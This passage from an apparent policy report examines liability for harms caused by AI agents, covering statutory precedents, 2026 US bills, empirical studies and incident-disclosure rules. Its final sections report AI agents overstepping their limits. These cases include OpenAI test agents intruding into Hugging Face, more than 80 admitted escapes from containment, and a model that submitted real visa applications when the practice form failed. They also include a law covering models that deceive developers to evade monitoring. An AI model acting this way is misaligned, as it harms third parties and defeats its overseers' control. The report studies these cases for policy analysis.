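In exchange, the industry accepted compulsory insurance. In 1966 Congress also made companies give up the defence that they had taken care, but only for the most serious accidents. Since 1975 reactor owners have had to help pay for one another's accidents, which has largely replaced the government's money. The total available is now about $16 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because victims were more certain to be paid than if they had to sue a bankrupt utility.

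### Vaccines

Under state product liability law, juries could find American vaccine makers liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Parents began suing in large numbers in the early 1980s over the whooping cough component of a childhood vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Later research mostly cleared the vaccine, but by the middle of the decade its makers faced more than 200 new suits a year. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the remaining one estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

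Vaccine makers asked Congress for protection from lawsuits, and paediatricians, who feared shortages, supported them. A parents' group, Dissatisfied Parents Together, wanted compensation without years in court. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave something to all three. Before suing a maker, an injured person must apply to a federal programme, which doesn't require proof of fault and presumes causation for listed injuries that appear within a set time. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against.

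The Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. Applicants can reject an award and sue, but not over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. Doctors and manufacturers also have to report suspected injuries, so the government learns about problems that no lawsuit would reveal.

### Light aircraft

A small plane can fly for fifty years, and in many states its maker could face a product liability claim at any point in that time. American makers delivered about 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 a year by the early 1990s. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits, and the machinists' union and the main pilots' association helped them lobby Congress.

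The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ends the maker's liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats that don't fly scheduled services 18 years after delivery. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. The Act creates no fund, and the industry accepted no new safety duty. Congress did get Cessna's promise to build small planes again, which the company kept. The limit doesn't apply to claims by people who were not on board or by patients being flown for emergency treatment, or when the maker knowingly hid a defect from regulators. Someone on the ground never chose to trust an old plane, and the engineering firm is in the same position.

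a16z recommends a time limit like this one for AI. It would do little for most developers, because they replace their models within a year or two. It would matter for open-weight models, which people can keep running indefinitely.

### Online platforms

In 1994 an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for $200 million. A New York judge ruled in May 1995 that Prodigy was responsible for the post as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. In 1991 a federal judge had found that its rival CompuServe, which did not review posts, was more like a bookshop and not liable for what it had no reason to know about. Together the rulings gave online companies a reason to stop removing abuse. (Stratton Oakmont's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

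Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden responded with a bill that the online services supported, and Congress passed it in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under the law, a platform is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it doesn't lose that protection by moderating. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applies even after a victim has told the company about a false post. Congress hoped that companies would moderate more, but did not require them to. The victim can still sue the author, who is often anonymous.

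### A cap with a fund, and immunity without one

In all four cases the industry said that liability would make it withdraw or change a service Congress wanted, but the statutes differ in who bears the loss. The nuclear and vaccine laws limit what one company pays and give the victim somebody else to collect from. The aircraft law and Section 230 leave the loss with the victim, although the aircraft law's limit does not apply to people on the ground. Ball's list of technologies that grew under waivers includes both kinds. Rocket companies, for example, must still insure against harm to strangers.

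A fund can compensate victims for losses above a liability cap, but it doesn't by itself make companies careful. Suppose Congress capped a developer's strict liability at $1 million for each accident. The developer in the freight example would then behave like the start-up that had only $1 million to lose, and would skip the $40,000 safeguard because it would reduce its expected liability by only $15,000. If a fund paid the engineering firm the other $3 million out of a flat tax on every agent, the firm would be fully compensated, but the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard. If the tax instead matched the fund's expected costs for each agent, it would be $45,000 lower for agents with the safeguard. The safeguard would then be worth buying, but somebody would have to check which agents have it.

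The nuclear, vaccine and aircraft industries already had federal regulators when they obtained limits on liability. Those regulators license reactors, approve vaccines and certify aircraft designs before anyone can use them. No statute gives an American agency such power over AI agents, so the best precedents for capping liability come from industries with much stricter regulation than AI developers now face. Section 230 is the one precedent without such a regulator, and it also imposed the fewest requirements on the companies it protected.

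### Whether harsh rules bring industry to the table

The four histories suggest another argument for a harsh default, which is that companies will accept duties to escape it. Ball partly agrees, writing that the cost of American tort law should motivate AI companies to find something better. On this view, it matters less whether strict liability is the right permanent rule, because Congress would soon replace it.

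The evidence is mixed. Nuclear companies and vaccine makers accepted substantial obligations in return for limits. Aircraft makers also faced a harsh default liability rule but gave up very little, and online companies obtained broad immunity within nine months of one trial judge's ruling. The harsh default drove each industry to Congress, but what the industry gave up depended on who else took part in the negotiations. Organised parents helped negotiate the vaccine law, whereas nobody represented the future victims of online defamation. Victims of AI agents seem more like the second group, since many don't know each other and some don't know they are victims.

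Industries also bargain by threatening to leave. AI developers are competing too hard to make that threat convincing, but they can appeal to the fear of losing to China instead. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican senators repeatedly raised that fear at a September 2026 hearing on rogue agents.

Current law also doesn't threaten AI companies with enough liability to force a bargain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. A company that may owe nothing to third parties its agent harms has little reason to give something up for protection from liability. Some AI companies do want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, which would give lawmakers something to bargain with. But Senator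 Josh Hawley rejected the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

A harsh default liability rule also does damage until Congress agrees on a bargain to replace it. Vaccine shortages began in 1984, two years before Congress acted, and light aircraft makers waited much longer for relief.

### The bills that followed the 2026 incidents

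Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because hacking law requires intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the main provisions of their AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

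Hawley said the bill was aimed at reckless design, but "should have known" describes negligence, so the developer's offence could make some carelessness a crime. Under such a law, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion could hack, since it was testing that ability. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not help the engineering firm if the freight developer had taken reasonable care, and it would not cover the false homicide tip or the flights in the wrong month, because neither involved hacking.

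Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that it would apply even to developers who had taken reasonable care. If the final text covers lost business records, the engineering firm could recover its $4 million, and the developer would have to include the residual loss in its agent's price. The two proposals therefore differ on exactly the cases in which negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, proposed an intermediate rule to the senators, with strict liability only for serious injuries and deaths connected with an AI cyberattack.

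In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced an older bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems and so settle whether software counts as a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* goes further on contracts, with a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" that could make the liability caps in vendors' terms harder to enforce.

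Other proposals would override state law, usually in return for new federal duties:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".
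- A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Trump America AI Act, another draft, pairs a duty of care with a narrower override. The law firm alert in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would let states pass more protective laws.

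Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so it would probably survive the three-year ban. It is less clear whether California's section 1714.46 would, because it was written for AI and limits what developers can argue in court. President Trump has also tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that threatens to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI. An executive order can't by itself override a state's tort law. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, describes a bill to repeal the order.

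None of these had become law by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the Hawley-Murphy bill had been introduced by the start of October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. The Senate talks had stalled by late September. In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the Obernolte-Trahan draft to fail because of opposition from industry and in Congress.

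Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in charge of both houses. Combining Trahan's two drafts would make a plausible bargain. Developers would get three years without new state rules on how they build models, and strangers would get a claim that doesn't require them to prove carelessness.

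## What heavier liability did to safety and innovation in earlier technologies

Nobody can yet measure whether strict liability makes AI developers safer, since the European directive does not cover software until 9 December 2026. The evidence therefore comes from older technologies whose makers faced or escaped heavier liability. Most of the studies test strict liability or a similar rule. Only one compares places with and without punitive damages, and none tests a penalty default.

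### Steamboat boilers

One historian estimates that exploding steamboats killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151, and Congress soon passed its first safety law for private industry. The 1838 Act treated an explosion as evidence that the owner had been negligent, unless the owner could show otherwise. That is close to strict liability and resembles the rule Ramakrishnan would apply to AI models that clearly malfunction. The Act also created inspectors, but it gave them no criteria, and their only income was the $5 that owners paid for each inspection.

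Congress tried again in 1852. Federal inspectors now had to license engineers and pilots and test every passenger boat's boilers once a year by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. At the owners' request, Congress dropped the presumption of negligence.

In 1966 the historian John Burke described these laws as the federal government rescuing passengers from an industry that had failed to police itself. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tested that account on western river traffic from 1825 to 1860 in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). They counted explosions per million person-miles (one person travelling one mile) and allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding.

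They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were too poor to be worth suing, so the harsher rule hardly changed what owners expected to pay. The 1852 Act had a large effect. From 1853 to 1860, explosions averaged 0.0024 per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0064 predicted from the earlier pattern.

By Langlois and colleagues' figures, the explosion rate averaged 0.0195 in the eight years up to 1838 and 0.0097 in the next eight. Using a model, they attribute the fall to improvements under way since the 1820s. That finding is uncertain because, with only one observation a year, it's hard to distinguish the gradual effect of a law from a trend.

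The 1852 result faces a similar doubt, because pumps that kept boilers full while a boat was docked became common just before the Act. Langlois and colleagues reran the analysis as if the change had come in 1848 or 1850 and found no effect for either year, which makes the Act the likelier cause. The result is good evidence for inspection but provides little evidence about combining inspection with harsher liability, since the same Act removed the harsher rule.

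### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation is a much larger experiment with strict liability. Injured workers in the United States generally had to prove negligence until the 1910s, when states began making employers pay for injuries at work whether or not anyone had been careless. In return, the states limited what workers could receive.

The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found that more generous workers' compensation was associated with fewer workplace deaths in the United States in the late twentieth century. Price Fishback, an economic historian, found the opposite in early twentieth-century coal mines, where death rates rose after states made it easier for workers to get compensation from employers.

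Both findings can be right. A factory owner can put a guard on a machine, and has good reason to if the insurer raises the premium after each accident. Coal miners in the period Fishback studied worked in separate underground rooms, were paid by the ton and seldom saw a foreman, so it was expensive for owners to make them stop digging to prop up the roof. Fishback suggested that owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise, and that miners took more risks once they could count on compensation.

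Neither study is close to an experiment. States with generous benefits may also have inspected workplaces more thoroughly, and coal mining was unusual. Still, the contrast suggests that strict liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the accident cheaply. A developer that can add a permission check to every copy of its agent is like the factory owner. A deployer whose agent works unwatched overnight is more like the mine owner, although the deployer can still limit the agent's access beforehand.

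### Light aircraft

The 1994 Act ended a maker's liability for a small plane after 18 years, which makes it possible to test the effects of strict product liability by looking at what happens when it is removed. A plane's design does not change when it turns 18, so any change in accidents at that point must come mostly from the people who own and fly it.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used accident records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 American aircraft. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act. Once the maker was no longer liable, a plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. They found almost the same reduction among only the planes that turned 18 after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared.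 Tabarrok's summary of the published version, in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), gives a reduction of about 13.6%.

People take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm, which economists call moral hazard. The owners who could no longer sue retired some planes and flew far less at night. Their pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, though this evidence comes only from planes that had crashed. Accidents fell partly because there was less flying, so not all of the drop reflects greater care.

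The study doesn't show how the Act affected the makers' care in designing planes, because a maker can hardly redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. A maker designing a new plane today might be less careful with parts that fail late in the plane's life, but it would take decades to find out.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and they estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots turned to homebuilt planes, which are even more dangerous. Liability probably didn't cause the whole drop in sales, since interest rates were also very high and many used planes were for sale. But if it caused even part of the drop, a rule meant to punish unsafe planes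 would have kept people flying less safe ones.

The pilots' behaviour is relevant to an agent's customers, such as the freight company deciding whether to buy its backup. But the engineering firm didn't know the agent existed, so it couldn't have taken more care in response to a change in the law.

### States without punitive damages

A few American states forbid or sharply restrict punitive damages. In 1998 Viscusi compared these states with the others on measures such as chemical accidents and toxic releases, and found no sign that punitive damages made companies safer. Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, replied that the comparison was too weak to detect such an effect.

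Eisenberg's criticism is persuasive. Only a handful of states lacked punitive damages, and a company that sells nationwide usually builds one product for every state. Punitive awards are also rare. If they added, say, 3% to what a chemical company expects to pay for accidents, even a company that responded fully would change its behaviour only a little, and ordinary differences between states would hide the change.

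The comparison also doesn't test punitive damages as Polinsky and Shavell would use them, because American juries don't scale awards up to reflect the chance that a company escapes liability. Viscusi's result is a reason to doubt that today's occasional large awards deter much, but it is little evidence against Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier.

### Research spending and new products

The main complaint about heavy liability is that it discourages new technology. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that the effect depends on how much the liability costs. Among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

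That fits the earlier example in which strict liability gave a developer a reason to spend $600,000 inventing a better permission check. But the study compares companies at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that companies with novel products both do more research and attract more lawsuits. More research also doesn't guarantee safer products.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) has stronger evidence because it studies a sudden rise in suppliers' liability risk. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Around the same time, silicone suppliers faced lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

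Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, had a smaller decline than American ones. DuPont's research didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

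DuPont could easily have paid the victims, and it eventually won most of the cases, but the business was too small to be worth the lawsuits. Suppose a start-up with $1 million builds the file-clearing agent on another company's model and pays that company $1,000 a year for each customer. If the law makes the supplier pay whatever the start-up can't, then for each customer the supplier faces a 0.5% chance each year of owing $3 million, an expected cost of $15,000 a year. It would have to raise its price fifteenfold or forbid the use of its model for clearing files.

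Hay and Spier's rule, which makes the manufacturer cover damages its customers can't pay, therefore has a drawback that isn't apparent from their argument for it. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because many of the firms are small and the harms are hard to predict. The comparison is limited, though, because DuPont sold a material and had no influence over the shape of a jaw implant, whereas a model's developer largely determines how an agent behaves. An exemption like the 1998 one would suit the supplier of a browser tool better than the company that trained the model.

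Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't count the benefits of withdrawal, such as patients avoiding faulty implants.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), examined lawsuits against the makers themselves. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over one kind of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that kind. The drop among its competitors was about half as large. Applications in other product lines didn't fall, and those for the affected kind of device recovered about two years after the lawsuit ended.

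The companies kept patenting, and more of their patents concerned safety. Problems reported with devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to involve death or injury. Galasso and Luo don't know how many patients used each device, so they can't calculate how often any of them caused harm. Their comparison also concerns actual lawsuits, not the legal rule that allows them.

Some of the delay in introducing new devices comes from legal advice rather than safety work. Lawyers warn companies that redesigning a device during a lawsuit could look like an admission that the old design was defective, and states have different rules on using such evidence. These lawsuits last about seven years on average. An AI developer that held back a safer version of its agent for that long would do a lot of damage, so courts handling agent cases would need a clear rule that a fix isn't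 an admission of a defect.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

Driver-assistance software is the closest earlier technology to AI agents, because it acts while a person is supposed to supervise it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

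In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, the first federal jury verdict over such a crash. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it.

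Bloom had also penalised Tesla for its conduct during the case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. The engineering firm could face the same problem with an agent's logs.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that McGee alone was to blame and that the company didn't show the "reckless disregard for human life" that Florida requires for punitive damages. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), business groups want the court to reject what they see as a new duty to install features that other cars don't have. AI developers would like the same protection, because many useful safeguards for agents are not yet standard.

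The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that limit depends on which compensation counts. The jury valued the victims' whole loss at about $129 million, and three times that is more than the $200 million it awarded in punitive damages. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement, which Tesla says contains the same limit.

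### Whether the verdict changed anything

Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla reached confidential settlements over two deaths in California, according to Carrier Management (2025). It settled another case over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash in September 2026, according to the OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026). But Tesla had settled similar cases before the verdict, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) reports that it won two Californian trials in 2023. The verdict probably made settling more attractive, which helps the families, but a settlement alone doesn't make the car safer.

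In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* says Tesla had 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars suspended for 30 days. By mid-February Tesla had stopped using the name in California and clarified when drivers have to supervise its Full Self-Driving system, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026).

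The threat to Tesla's licence explains that change much better than the verdict does, because the threat came with a deadline and Tesla acted within it. The verdict may have added some pressure, since the jury heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Tesla made the biggest change to its warnings earlier, in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the alerts for inattentive drivers after a federal safety investigation.

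There is no public evidence that Tesla or another carmaker redesigned its software because of the verdict. That may be because $243 million is only about 0.25% of Tesla's annual revenue, or because the company still hopes to win on appeal. A single verdict against one company also provides no comparison group.

Tesla has also tried to change the law. One of its lobbying firms in Florida recently began working on liability for driver-assistance systems. A Florida bill would have limited the makers' liability and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

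### Why the results differ

The cases differ in how much the defendant stood to lose compared with what it earned, and in whether an outside body inspected the product.

| Case | Expected liability beside earnings | Outside inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats after 1838 | Very small, since few victims sued | Weak | No measurable effect on explosions |
| Steamboats after 1852 | Very small | Annual pressure tests | Explosions more than 60% below the predicted rate |
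| Average American manufacturer, 1980s | Moderate | Varied | 15% more research spending |
| Light aircraft, 1976 to 1986 | Very large | Federal certification | New sales fell sharply |
| Suppliers of implant materials after 1990 | Very large for that line of business | Federal approval of the riskiest implants | Implant patents fell by 36% |

The size of liability costs relative to profits explains the innovation results fairly well. Moderate costs went together with more research, and companies cut back or left when costs far exceeded profits. This ratio matters more than the dollar amount, which is why a company as rich as DuPont could give up on implants while Tesla kept selling cars.

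Insurance explains less, because it can't account for DuPont, which could pay without it. It may help to explain the lower death rates under workers' compensation, because insurers charged larger employers according to their accident records. Steamboat owners faced no such pricing, since liability insurance hardly existed in 1838. But none of these studies compares insured and uninsured companies that were otherwise alike, so the case for compulsory AI insurance is still mostly theoretical.

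The strongest evidence on safety is for inspection, but it consists of only one statistical study of steamboats and the timing of Tesla's changes. The aircraft and implant studies can't show what liability would have done alone, because regulators supervised both industries throughout. *Product and Occupational Liability* (Viscusi 1991) argues that regulatory agencies are better suited than courts to judging a product's design. The steamboat evidence is consistent with that, though the 1838 inspectors show that a badly designed agency achieves very little.

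### What is different about AI agents

AI agents change much faster than any of these products. Jurors decided the Benavides case more than six years after the crash, and a verdict that slow about an agent would usually concern a version no longer sold. But a developer can update every copy on its own servers overnight, whereas steamboat owners had to replace their boilers one boat at a time. Liability might then improve agents more quickly than it improved earlier products, provided that developers respond to the threat of a verdict instead of waiting for one.

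An AI developer can copy its safeguards at no cost, while a manufacturer has to fit a part to each machine, so moderate liability should encourage more safety from the developer. But copying also spreads flaws, and one flaw can hurt thousands of strangers in the same week. That could push the developer's liability from the moderate range, where Viscusi and Moore found more research, into the very high range, where they found less. Open-weight models differ because their users are as scattered and as hard to collect damages from as the steamboat owners of 1838.

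Most of the people in these studies were pilots, patients, passengers or workers, who had some dealings with the company or knew about the danger. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were strangers to Tesla, like the engineering firm in the freight example, and their case is the only one here whose victims had no reason to expect the harm. The extra care that Helland and Tabarrok found among pilots can't offset weaker liability when the victims are strangers, so their study is a poor argument for limiting liability for agents that hurt third parties.

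The earlier technologies also killed and injured people, harms that people notice and courts compensate. AI agents have mostly caused financial losses and intrusions, some of which nobody noticed for months. If steamboat explosions led to few lawsuits, a presumption of negligence would probably lead to even fewer over copied passwords.

Inspection may be the hardest lesson to transfer to AI agents, because nobody has a test for them comparable to the simple, effective one that inspectors used on boilers in 1852. If a boiler held water at one and a half times its working pressure, it was unlikely to burst at normal pressure. That test rested on research from the 1830s, when the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions. The institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry, and they disproved a popular theory that the water turned into hydrogen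 and exploded. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the federal rules did. An AI agent, by contrast, may pass every trial its developer sets and then behave differently in a system it has never encountered.

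## Disclosure and oversight: do firms report more or hide more

If tests can't show how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar system, regulators and courts have to learn from failures in real systems. The developer usually holds the records of those failures. Supporters of penalty defaults expect a harsh rule to make developers disclose them, because disclosing lets developers escape the rule. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage disclosure.

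### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that tests its product for a danger can show a jury that it was diligent. But if it finds the danger, it also creates evidence that the product can cause the harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that a company that cares only about money may decide not to test. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can punish them for not testing. AI developers mostly have no such regulator, and they employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

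Suppose the developer in the freight example searches its logs and finds that its agents destroyed records worth $4 million at each of four firms, only one of which would have worked out what happened. Under strict liability, the developer pays $16 million if it tells all four firms and $4 million if it says nothing. If the search later comes to light, a jury may add punitive damages for the silence, so the developer would have been better off not searching.

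Under negligence, a developer that had taken care could in theory tell all four firms and owe nothing, while a careless one would have the same reason to stay silent as before. Ramakrishnan therefore regards strict liability as a partial solution at most, and possibly worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Under strict liability, proof of carelessness matters less, but proof that the product caused the harm costs the developer more. A developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no logs of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. A jury can hold the decision to publish the weights against the developer under negligence, but under strict liability nobody has to ask whether that decision was reasonable.

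Lawsuits also reveal information. A claimant who has to prove carelessness will demand internal documents about how the company tested its product. Ramakrishnan cites the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. His family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. A claimant under strict liability has less reason to seek such documents.

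Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure. They rely partly on research into nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. These are expectations rather than evidence of what companies paid. The nuclear industry also has inspectors, yet Kierans and colleagues describe Japanese managers who, before the Fukushima disaster, overlooked uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures.

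### When other industries had to report

In 2003 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. In the autumn of 2004 the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that it had sold records to criminals posing as businesses. In early 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, and it told more than 100,000 people elsewhere only after other states' attorneys general protested. The company evidently wouldn't have told them without legal or political pressure.

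*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that passed breach disclosure laws at different times, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. The laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. The complaint figures are rough because victims often don't know how a thief got their details, and the study can't show how many breaches companies still hid.

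In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and hid the breach for a year. The FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, so legal pressure may have made it more secretive. In 2018 Uber paid the states $148 million, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC.

Aviation relies more on protecting people who report. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected reports of such near misses and removed the names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension,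 unless there was an accident or a crime.

Denmark provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A 2001 law made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed promptly, but made it an offence not to report. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the following year. The increase is too large to be explained by more mistakes, so nearly all of it must come from more reporting. Because the protection and the penalty for silence took effect together, their effects can't be separated, but both resemble what a penalty default is meant to do.

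Hospitals have tested whether disclosing errors raises their costs. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Their study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A later study of Massachusetts hospitals, which had a comparison group, found smaller improvements at some hospitals and no increase in claims or costs at any.

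Many states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, but this protection seems to work less well without an offer of compensation. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined malpractice claims against most of the country's doctors in one specialty and found that those who didn't perform surgery were more likely to be sued in states with these laws. An apology can alert a patient to a mistake they would never have noticed. An AI developer faces the same problem when it tells a stranger about an intrusion.

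The driverless taxi company Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash even though it had a great deal to lose by doing so. The day after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, its staff met regulators and tried to play a video of the crash over a poor connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. An outside law firm's review found that they had meant the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Three agencies fined the company only about $2.1 million in total, but its chief executive resigned and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. The suspended permits cost Cruise far more than the fines did. AI developers need no such permit, so a regulator would have less to take away from one that gave an incomplete account.

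### What AI companies had to report in 2026

California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It doesn't require them to tell the victims or the public. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

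KQED reads that exclusion as covering the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The state could argue that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not an escape from OpenAI's own network. But the state would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and the argument would not help third parties who don't know that an agent has been in their systems.

Data breach laws put the duty to notify on the company whose records were stolen. Hugging Face might therefore have had to notify its users if OpenAI's agents had taken their personal data, but OpenAI had no equivalent duty.

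Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI and received mostly public material and redacted messages, but also an admission of more than 80 losses of control. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment. The public seems to have learned the number from the state's lawsuit. OpenAI had published a detailed account of the intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public, but apparently not a count of the other incidents.

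The companies may not know the full number of incidents either. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) described investigations in late September that included incidents on government websites. On 8 and 9 October, Anthropic reported some of its own, including the false homicide tip and 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

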